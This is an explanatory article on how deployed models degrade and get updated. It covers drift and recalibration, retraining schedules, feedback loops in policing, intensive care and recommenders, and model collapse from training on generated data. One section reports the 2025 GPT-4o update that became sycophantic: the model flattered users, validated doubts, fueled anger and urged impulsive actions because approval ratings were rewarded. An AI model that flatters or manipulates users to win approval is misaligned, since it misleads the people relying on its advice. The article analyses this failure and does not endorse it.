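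A release's distance from a model's training cutoff did not explain the gap either. Cipollone and colleagues blame training data that mixes many versions without distinguishing them. If they are right, models retrained on newer code would learn about recent releases but still mix up which functions belong to which release.

Giving a model documentation for a library change doesn't always make its code run. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 library changes. Among programs where the model tried to use the new version, 42.6% ran when the prompt included only a short description of the change, and 66.4% ran when it included full documentation. Most of these models were small or several years old, so current ones probably do better.

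### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. A common method works with the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a moves all the predictions up or down, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. In the clinic example, the odds of illness before testing fall from 100:900 to 20:980, or to 0.18 times their earlier value. Setting a to ln(0.18), about −1.7, and b to 1 turns the reported 47% into the correct 14%.

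Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because it estimates only two numbers. But as long as b is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, so recalibration can't improve AUROC. The clinic would still have 98 false alarms unless it raised the alarm threshold, which would mean missing more ill patients.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* describes a case where adjusting the intercept would probably be enough, without rebuilding the model. In records from Polish intensive-care units between 2010 and 2020, the links between 15 of 37 risk factors and death differed significantly between periods, even after adjustment for other factors. These changes partly canceled out, and a model fitted to earlier data still ranked later patients well. Its main fault was that it predicted too many deaths.

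Recalibration can also leave a lot of error. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* evaluated a model with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The score worsened from 0.088 in the original tests to 0.326 on patients from 2024. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to almost zero but lowered the Brier score only to 0.207. The model had trained on just 210 cases, so it may have been fragile from the start.

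### How often to retrain

Retraining can change the ranking as well as the probabilities. Williams and colleagues compared ten schedules at the Perth hospital, including these:

| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every 3 months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every 6 months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every 3 years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
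| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing power. Retraining every six months did slightly better than retraining every three, so luck with timing probably matters too. A model retrained just before a major change is soon out of date, whereas retraining just after the change lets it learn from the new conditions. Most of the benefit was in the bed forecasts. In the earlier simulation with emergency patients, quarterly retraining was no better than six-monthly, but that comparison used AUROC and could have missed a benefit of this kind.

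Frequent retraining suits this hospital because each run takes about five minutes and staff soon know whether a child was admitted. In other settings the delay is much longer. If a model predicts suicide attempts over the next year, complete outcomes are known only after a year. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested an algorithm that learns when retraining is worthwhile despite such delays. A cautious version outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings, which suggests that when a model is retrained can matter as much as how often.

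Fully retraining a large language model every time a fact changes is too expensive, as *Temporal Generalization* (2025) notes. Search and current documentation are cheaper, though they have faults.

Xiong and colleagues try to reduce the need for retraining. Their method combines models from earlier years with one trained on recent data, and keeps the combinations that still work reasonably well today. It then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across that set. In hospital records from 2005 to 2021, the method kept predictions of suicide attempts more stable through the change in diagnosis codes and the pandemic. It should work best when the future resembles a mixture of the past and present.

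### When an update makes matters worse

A new model trained on a small recent sample can overfit, and replacing the old model discards what it had learned from more data. Davis, Walsh and Matheny therefore question retraining by default, since recalibration sometimes works just as well.

An update can also improve predictions for most patients and worsen them for some. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, with data from 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained the models on data from 2013 and recalibrated them over the next ten years whenever an automatic check detected that calibration had worsened. These updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the performance gaps between Black and white patients or between women and men. Each correction applied to everyone, and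 91% of the patients were men, so a correction that suited patients overall could easily be wrong for women.

During a sudden disruption, it may be safer to turn the model off. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and the model was temporarily turned off. Retraining it then would have meant learning from a few highly unusual weeks.

Retraining is also risky when the model has influenced the new data, as in the earlier example of nurses giving extra care to the veterans that CAN flagged.

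## Feedback loops between a model and its data

When a model's decisions shape its next training data, the result can look like ordinary drift, but retraining may reinforce it instead of correcting it.

### Five types of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort these loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
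|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, so it gets even less of their speech to learn from. |
| Individual | The people themselves | A news feed shifts its readers' political opinions. |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying an approved loan raises the borrower's credit score. |
| Outcome | The result the model predicts | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. |
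| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A bank finds out who repays only among the people it lends to. |

If veterans flagged by CAN received extra care, this would create an outcome loop, because the care would change who ends up in hospital. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a bank's decisions can affect who applies for loans, their credit scores and whether they repay.

Some people deliberately change their behavior to get a better result from a model. A loan applicant may open extra credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming more able to repay, and the bank's next model then learns from records in which credit lines predict repayment less well than before.

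### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They describe retraining as a repeated step:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results from using the current model. Each new model is therefore the best fit to data that the previous model helped to shape.

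The simplest case is a model that outputs a single number, where the average outcome is 10 + e × prediction. The number e measures the strength of the feedback. With squared error as the loss, the best fit is the average of the observed outcomes, so retraining gives:

next prediction = 10 + e × current prediction

If e is 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, retraining produces predictions of 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to 20 by e, which here halves it. A prediction of 20 produces an average outcome of 20, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

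With e = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, rising by more each time. With e = 1, they rise by 10 each time and never settle.

Feedback can also reduce the outcome a model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish these self-negating loops from self-fulfilling ones, which produce more of the predicted outcome. A negative e represents a self-negating loop. With e = −0.5, the predictions run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. With e = −1, they alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

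For models with many weights, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

When the weights move by one unit, the data can move by at most ε, the sensitivity. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least γ, and its slope can change by at most β per unit change in the weights or the data. For squared error in the one-number example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires e to lie between −1 and 1.

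Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature requirement. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact threshold for gradient descent, and that without enough curvature even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. The theory is therefore most reassuring for simple models, such as a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

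Data that the model doesn't influence makes retraining more stable. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining converges under a weaker condition when the training set includes such data. Suppose e is 1.5, but half of the training cases come from people whom the model never affects and whose average outcome stays at 10. The overall average is then 10 + 0.75 × prediction, and retraining settles at 40 instead of diverging. But 40 is wrong for both groups, since the average outcome is 10 for the unaffected people and 70 for the others.

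A stable model also doesn't always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias moves slightly toward whatever the model predicts. With suitable numbers, retraining settles on a 62.5% chance of heads, which is exactly right. If the model predicted 66.7% instead, heads would come up only 63.3% of the time, but the average squared error would be slightly lower because the higher prediction makes the coin less random. Similarly, a lending model's error could be low partly because high interest rates pushed borrowers into default.

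### Predictive policing

Police in Los Angeles, Baltimore and other US cities have used software to decide where to patrol. The software can learn from crimes that patrols discover, which are limited to the places they go.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a feedback loop with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

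Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each color, an average of 52% of new balls are black. Once 60% of the balls in the urn are black, an average of 62% of new ones are black. The share of black balls is always higher among new balls than in the urn, and the researchers prove that B eventually gets every patrol, although a split in proportion to crime would send only 52% there. Even if both areas had the same crime rate, the split would settle at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the software would never learn that the areas were equal.

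The researchers then simulated patrols using historical police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. When they compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up receiving all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it, even though the researchers assumed that these reports reflected the true crime rates.

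Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested the same concern with real crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. They compared PredPol, a predictive policing program, with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime has been densest. They ran hot spots policing once with a month of records and once with a year or more.

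Bias often grew over the 300 simulated days, but not steadily. The gap in police presence between Black and white neighborhoods sometimes narrowed when officers started out concentrated in one group's neighborhoods and then shifted toward the other's. In those settings, the gap might have widened again in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued. When the simulation included all types of crime, the shift was mostly toward white neighborhoods.

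PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight, a trend the averages don't show. The same happened in six settings with the month-based version of hot spots policing and in three with the version that used longer records.

The two studies are compatible. Ensign and colleagues held crime rates fixed, so nothing could interrupt the loop. In the Baltimore simulation, crime moved around, and new reports could pull officers away from areas where they had gathered. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification can subside and then return. Because real crime patterns and feedback changed together, the simulation can't separate their effects precisely.

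Neither study shows how much these loops affect real policing. The Baltimore simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gives every neighborhood the same reporting rate and leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols. Semsar and colleagues cite a 2018 field trial that found no evidence of racial bias in arrests when an algorithm, rather than human analysts, chose the patrol areas. However, that trial didn't examine where police would concentrate after the algorithm had been in use for a long time.

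### Intensive care

In hospitals, a useful prediction often prompts treatment that makes the prediction wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls that low, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

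Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. Treatment prevents 40 of these cases, so only 20 appear in the records. A model retrained on these records learns that patients with the same warning signs have a 20% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts stop. Doctors may then treat such patients later, so the cases return and the next retraining restores the alerts. The alerts alternate in the same way as with e = −1, and patients come to harm in every other round.

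Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect on a published model. They assumed that doctors treated some flagged patients who had not been treated in the original data, and that treatment prevented some bad outcomes. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell substantially, even though the model was as good as before. The researchers warn that hospitals might respond by updating or even abandoning a model that helps patients.

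A model's predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients above 10%, so this patient goes without it and dies. After more such deaths, a retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the records won't show that these patients could now benefit.

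Using a model can cause harm even when its predictions are highly accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model to predict survival and treats only the patients expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who no longer get it die sooner, the difference in survival between the groups widens, and the model still ranks patients accurately.

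They also prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes. If patients with a predicted risk of 60% still have bad outcomes 60% of the time, acting on the prediction hasn't helped them. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could therefore withdraw the useful sepsis model and keep the harmful radiotherapy one.

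### Recommender systems

A video service learns what people like mainly from how they respond to the videos it shows them. Suppose 6% of viewers would click on a new video, compared with 5% for an established one. If the service shows the new video ten times, there is a 54% chance that nobody clicks. If nobody does, and the service then always shows the video with the higher observed click rate, it stops showing the new one and never learns that it was better.

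Ordinary tests can miss this mistake because the test data comes from the same record of shown items. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies evaluated their methods on past data without updating the model. Their own search found only 24 studies that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds of retraining, in simulations or with live users. Testing over repeated rounds matters because some remedies work at first in simulations and later fail.

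Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of loop separately in a recommender with 1,000 users, two groups and a single item to recommend. To test the sampling loop, they made group 2 less interested in the item on average. Users who didn't get the recommendation left, and newcomers were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at about that level.

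The individual loop polarized users, since a user's interest grew each time the item was recommended and shrank each time it wasn't. In the model loop, which recorded clicks only for recommended items, predictions quickly became accurate for group 1 but stayed poor for group 2 much longer. The predictions for group 2 eventually improved because random variation led the system to recommend the item to a few of its members, which gave the system data to learn from.

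The feature loop removed a bias. The system at first underestimated group 2's interest, but new clicks gradually corrected the estimate, and the error disappeared after about 50,000 steps. These models are deliberately simple, so the numbers don't predict what would happen on a real platform. They show that a feedback loop can reduce a model's errors as well as add to them, depending on what the new data measures.

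### Rewards from user approval

Rewards based on users' reactions, like those Cursor uses, create a feedback loop if users reward answers for pleasing them and the next version of the model produces more pleasing answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

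The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer gets 0.84 and the flattering one 0.66. If quality counts for only 40% and approval for 60%, the honest answer gets 0.72 and the flattering one 0.78. Reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely, although nobody has told the model to flatter. OpenAI hasn't said in either account how much weight it gave each signal, and it presents its explanation as an early assessment.

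OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

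The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval can do well on such a test even if its advice has gotten worse. The testers' doubts were more useful because they came from outside this feedback loop.

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

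This was one bad update rather than a slow decline over many rounds. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier model. If the company had kept the update and trained the next version on reactions to its answers, the problem could have grown.

### Ways to break the loop, and their costs

Randomizing some decisions provides evidence about cases the model would otherwise ignore. A video service can fill a small share of its slots at random to give new videos a fair chance, though users then see some worse recommendations. A bank would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default. In intensive care, assigning treatment at random may be unethical.

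Developers can also adjust records for how likely the system was to collect them. If police visit area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, Ensign and colleagues discard 90% of the records of crimes that patrols discover in A and 10% of those in B. In their urn simulations, this adjustment brought the split of patrols close to the true crime rates. But if both areas have the same amount of crime, it discards 82 of every 100 records. Giving more weight to records from less-visited areas avoids discarding data, but a few records from a seldom-visited area can then dominate the result. Neither method helps if police never visit an area.

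A held-out population shows what happens without the model. A hospital could hide the sepsis model's warnings for a randomly chosen group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the warnings, since patients whose warnings are hidden may get worse care.

Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign whole hospitals or wards to use the model or not, and compare how their patients fare. This measures whether the model helps, not just whether its predictions come true. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. The GPT-4o case also shows that a comparison group is useful only if the developer measures the right outcome.

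Causal correction tries to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on the prediction. Ansari and colleagues' method corrects the share of alarms that were right:

corrected share = observed share + (bad outcomes prevented / number of alarms)

In the sepsis example, the observed share is 20 out of 100. Adding the 40 prevented cases gives 60%, the model's true performance. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. However, it is hard to know how many cases the treatment prevented. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look harmful. Correcting for this requires data on every factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that none is missing. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction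 per patient or hospital stay.

A more ambitious approach is to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The hospital could then give ECMO to the patients who would benefit most from it, instead of those most likely to survive. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models should ideally be trained on randomized trials, which may not exist for a given treatment. Adding "received treatment" as an input to an ordinary model instead can make its predictions even less accurate, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

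## How training on generated data causes model collapse

A generative model can produce text or images that end up in the next model's training set, so each model's errors can carry over to its successors. Recommenders and police software influence their training data indirectly, through what people do or which cases get recorded.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) divides model collapse into an early and a late stage. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution has little in common with the original and often has much less variety. Other researchers define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes collapse, which comes from training on generated data, from catastrophic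 forgetting, which comes from switching tasks.

### The loop and its three sources of error

The simplest version of the loop works as follows:

1. Train a model on real data.
2. Sample a synthetic dataset of the same size from the model.
3. Train a new model on the synthetic data alone, then return to step 2.

Discarding all earlier data keeps the mathematics simple, though *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that in practice data is more likely to accumulate.

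Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse mainly to finite samples. A finite dataset never exactly matches the distribution it was drawn from, and it may contain no examples of some rare cases. This error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Limited expressiveness means the model can't represent the true distribution however much data it gets. Suppose the data has two separate peaks and the model is a single bell curve. The best-fitting curve puts a lot of probability between the peaks, where there may be almost no data. Without other sources of error, this error occurs only in the first generation, because the second model trains on data from a single bell curve, which it can fit perfectly.

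Learning is imperfect even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because gradient descent tends toward some solutions over others and the loss may not measure quite what the developer wants.

These errors interact. A more flexible model can represent the true distribution better, but it can also fit random features of its training sample. If an overfitted model gives high probability to something that never occurs in reality, the next model's training data will contain many examples of it, with nothing to mark them as wrong.

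### How rare cases disappear

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, even if every model fits its data perfectly. Suppose an event has a probability of 1/M and the synthetic dataset contains M independent draws. The event should appear once on average, but the chance that it never appears is:

(1 − 1/M)^M ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

If a rare item is missing from the data a model generates, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. If the item appears more often than expected, the next model overestimates its probability, but its count keeps fluctuating and can still reach zero later. Shumailov and colleagues show that repeated training on generated data eventually leaves only one kind of item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so an item that starts at 20% becomes the only one in a fifth of runs and disappears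 in the rest.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes for a model that only reproduces word frequencies. If a word appears c times in a large original dataset, the chance that it survives k rounds of sampling and refitting is approximately:

1 − exp(−c × gₖ)

Here g₁ is 1, and each later value is gₖ = 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). The formula gives these chances of survival:

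| Appearances in the original data | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

After ten rounds, most of the words that appeared once are gone, while nearly all the common ones remain. This is early collapse, and scores on a test dominated by common words would barely change. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared, so frequent words could last for very many rounds. Their calculation treats words one at a time, but a real corpus also contains many facts and phrasings that appear only once or twice, and these would be as easily lost as the words in the top row.

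### Why the typical variance shrinks but the average doesn't

A similar loss happens with continuous data. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, which measures its spread. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the current curve and uses them to estimate the next one:

new variance = sum of squared distances from the sample mean / 99

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average. If the original variance is 1, the expected variance is still 1 after any number of generations, but in a typical run the variance halves about every 69 generations.

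A simpler example shows how both can be true. Suppose the variance starts at 1 and either grows by 50% or halves in each generation, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, so the expected variance never changes. But one increase and one decrease multiply the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and after five of each it has fallen to 0.24. One run in 1,024 gets ten increases in a row and reaches 58. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1, while the variance shrinks in most runs.

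In the Gaussian loop, the factors are much closer to 1, usually within about 14%. Because they multiply, their logarithms add up, and the average logarithm determines what happens in a typical run. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, shows that this average is slightly below −1/(n − 1) for a sample of n numbers. For n = 100 it is about −0.0101, which gives a halving time of:

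ln(2) / 0.0101 ≈ 69 generations

After 690 generations, the typical variance is about a thousandth of the original. Only about 3% of runs still have a variance above 1, and they account for nearly all of the average variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1, so it eventually shrinks in these runs too.

The mean moves as well, because the average of 100 draws never exactly equals the mean of the curve they came from. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the original distribution and the current one grows without limit. Ott shows that in any single run, however, the distance settles at a finite value. As the variance shrinks, the samples lie closer together and the mean moves less, until it practically stops. A typical run therefore ends as a narrow spike away from the original mean.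 The expected squared distance still grows without limit because in rare runs the variance stays large long enough for the mean to move very far.

The halving time grows in proportion to the sample size, so with a million numbers per generation it would be about 690,000 generations. Suresh and colleagues therefore expect collapse to be slow when samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal. If a model trained on a large dataset deteriorates broadly within ten generations, something other than finite samples is probably contributing.

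### The Nature experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a pretrained language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured its perplexity, which is exp(average loss). Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity on the test text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

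The researchers cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. A model with no errors would have reproduced the original text. The researchers then fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, had it continue the same real blocks, and repeated the process for nine generations.

The models wrote with five-way beam search. At each token, this method keeps the five most probable partial continuations and drops the others. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, in two versions:

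| | No original data kept | 10% of original data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data per generation | 5 | 10 |
| Real examples in later generations | None | A new random 10% each time |
| Effect on perplexity | Worse by 20 to 28 points | Only minor degradation |

For models trained without original data, the paper gives the result as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most likely means a rise of 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, because the first model scored 34 and the paper's chart runs from 35 to 60. The rise is large, but these scores are still much better than the 115 of the model without fine-tuning. Measured by loss, the later models kept a little over half of the benefit of fine-tuning on real text.

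Models trained with 10% of the original data clearly did better, but they were also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real examples.

The researchers also used the first model to measure how probable the later generations' text was. With each generation, more of the text had a high probability under the first model, as the theory predicts when models lose the rare cases in the tails of the real data. The later models also added errors of their own, producing a new tail of text that the first model would almost never have written.

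The paper's best-known example starts with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model still wrote about architecture, though it dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Language models often repeat themselves even without training on generated data, so researchers tested whether repetition was causing the collapse. They penalized repeated phrases, which led the models to choose less suitable continuations. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

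### Small models, fine-tuning and beam search

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards. A larger model might make smaller errors in each generation, but it isn't clear that size protects against collapse, since Xie and Hu cite work in which larger models amplified it.

Fine-tuning probably limited the damage. Each training cycle began with a model that had already learned English from human text, and the researchers thought it reasonable to expect only moderate changes. They chose fine-tuning because repeated pretraining would have used too much energy. Even when no original data was retained for training, real text still entered the loop because the models generated each synthetic passage as a continuation of a real one. The researchers also used real validation text to choose the base model for later generations, and they note that collapse could be worse without this step. However, the experiment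 measured how well the models kept a narrow adaptation to Wikipedia text, so it provides little evidence about their general abilities.

Beam search probably made the damage worse. Suppose writers continue a sentence with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Random sampling would keep both in a large dataset. Always choosing the more probable word would remove the other in one generation, however large the dataset. Beam search compares whole continuations instead of single words, but it also favors the most probable ones. Xie and Hu describe the same effect with other common settings that make a model's word choices less random. The Nature experiment can't separate this loss from the loss due to finite samples, so how quickly its models degraded is a poor guide to what would happen with ordinary random sampling.

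### Model autophagy disorder

Shumailov's team posted an early version of its work, *The Curse of Recursion*, in May 2023. That July, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from work on images and called the problem "model autophagy disorder". Autophagy means self-eating, and the abbreviation MAD refers to mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed containing the remains of other cattle.

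The researchers trained each new model from scratch. One series used StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photos of faces, and another used a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They also varied how selective the sampling was, because people usually keep the best-looking outputs and many image generators have a setting that favors typical ones. The selectivity is set by a number λ, which ranges from 1 (unbiased sampling) to 0 (only the most typical outputs).

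In the Gaussian example, λ multiplies the variance before each round of sampling. With 100 samples and λ = 0.8, the typical variance halves about every three generations, compared with every 69 from sampling error alone. A mild preference for typical outputs can therefore shrink the variance much faster than sampling error does.

The image models behaved similarly. When they trained only on unselected synthetic images, both quality and diversity declined. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces became stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. Selective sampling preserved or improved the quality of individual images but made diversity fall faster, which a developer who checked images one by one could miss.

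Alemohammad and colleagues then kept the full set of real images in every generation's training data. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even though the face models also trained on synthetic images from all earlier generations. When each generation received enough fresh real data, the models' quality settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. In simulations with Gaussians, a modest amount of synthetic data even helped.

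They criticize Shumailov's team for only fine-tuning its language models and for leaving out selective sampling. The first criticism is fair. The second applies to the mathematics but not really to the language experiment published in Nature, which used beam search, a strong form of selection.

### How errors build up in diffusion models

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) calculates how quickly fresh data removes old errors. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps, using a network that has learned how to change the image at each step. Some of the network's mistakes cancel out, and the rest distort the final images.

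In each generation, a share α of the training data is fresh and real, and the rest comes from the current model. Nothing marks which examples are synthetic, so the next model learns the mixture:

training distribution = α × real distribution + (1 − α) × current model's distribution

The mixture differs from reality by only (1 − α) times as much as the current model does. The researchers measure the difference with the χ² divergence, an average of squared relative errors, so mixing in fresh data multiplies it by (1 − α)². Training then adds a new error:

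next divergence ≈ (1 − α)² × current divergence + new error

An error from m generations ago has therefore shrunk to (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size. The table compares this prediction with simulations on artificial data with ten dimensions and five clusters.

| Fresh data | Old error left after 1 generation | After 5 generations | Simulated data after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | Increasingly scattered |
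| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | Somewhat spread out, but with its structure intact |
| 90% | 1% | Almost none | Stable |

A similar pattern appeared with small images of clothing. With little fresh data, the artificial data became more spread out, whereas the variance in the Gaussian loop shrinks. Testing only for shrinking variety could therefore miss this form of collapse.

Fresh data reduces inherited errors but can't prevent new ones. If every generation adds the same error, the approximate formula predicts that the divergence will settle at 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the divergence can't disappear if new errors never fall below some minimum. The divergence stays bounded if the new errors shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite.

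These results apply only when the errors in each generation are small. Keeping them small may take exponentially more training examples as the number of dimensions grows, although images may need fewer because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The analysis also leaves out the error from removing noise in separate steps instead of continuously. It is still unknown whether repeated training eventually settles on one fixed distribution.

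## When model collapse is avoided

A model trained only on its predecessor's output degrades because each generation adds errors that nothing corrects. However, developers usually keep at least some of their old data, and continuing to train on it can prevent collapse.

### Three ways to reuse data

Researchers compare three retraining regimes. In the replace regime, each new model trains only on the previous model's output. In the accumulate regime, each new model trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data generated so far. In the fixed-budget regime, the data also accumulates, but each model trains on a random sample of it, and the sample size stays constant.

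Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 real examples and every model generates 1,000 more. The tenth model then trains on:

| Regime | Real examples | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accumulate | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Fixed budget | About 100 | About 900 |

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider the fixed-budget setting the most realistic. Published records of the Llama, GPT and Phi models show that developers reuse some old data and add new web text. Computing power limits how much data they can train on.

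### Why errors stay bounded when data accumulates

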